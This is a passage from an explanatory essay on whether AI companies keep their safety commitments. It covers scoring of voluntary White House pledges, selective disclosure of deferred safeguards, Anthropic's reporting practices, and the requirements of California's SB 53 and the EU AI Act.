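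Companies could get some points without having a safeguard. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce either. Several of the others got the points because the commitment didn't apply to them. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

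The assistant's makers could get a point by stating publicly that they log every tool call, even if the log didn't help trace Priya's fake secret. Only a test inside the company would reveal that failure.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as completion, and that companies report what they did about each one, perhaps six months later, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed as a result. The White House commitments had no such deadline and no penalty, so a zero could mean that a company had abandoned the work, hadn't started it, or had finished it without telling anyone.

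### What outsiders never see

Companies choose which of their deferrals to publish. Suppose one defers 20 safeguards and announces the five it is most confident of finishing. It completes four of those and three of the other 15. Outsiders see a completion rate of 80%, but the rate for all 20 is 35%.

Publishing more can also make a company look worse than its rivals. Most of the evidence that Anthropic dropped a promise and loosened a standard comes from Anthropic's own changelog. Critics would have had much less evidence against a company that never made the promise, or that replaced an old policy without listing the changes. So it would be a mistake to rank companies by how many broken promises outsiders can find, because companies would learn to promise less, which is close to what GovAI fears.

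Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to disclose when it has removed something from a public risk report and to let at least 200 employees read the full version. This arrangement resembles a restricted register, with enough readers that someone might object if the public version were misleading.

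Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. Anthropic could miss its goals and still pass if it reported every miss correctly and on time.

### What the law requires companies to finish

California and the European Union both require the largest AI developers to keep safety records. Neither generally requires a company to finish every safeguard it has written down, but both sets of rules can sometimes have that effect.

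California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

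Suppose a framework states that the company will log all internal use of its models by 1 June. If the company misses the date without changing the text, it has broken the framework and the state could take it to court. If in May it moves the date to 1 September and publishes a reason, it has probably complied. SB 53 therefore makes it fairly easy to abandon a safeguard, but hard to do so without telling the public. It may also encourage companies to keep uncertain plans out of their frameworks. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific requirements in documents separate from its roadmap, so missing a roadmap goal wouldn't necessarily break the law.

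The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating results as well as plans. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can't escape those duties by rewriting its framework, and the European Commission can fine a provider that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't specify which safeguards a provider needs, so a company could drop one it had planned and argue that another is sufficient.

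A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to describe which safeguards they will need as their models become more dangerous, to explain changes to their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The last commitment is a release gate, although the company makes the first judgement about whether a model passes.

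The Act is most specific about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so a provider couldn't lawfully sell one and add logging later. Those rules don't apply yet, and an assistant that answers office email probably wouldn't count as high-risk when they do.
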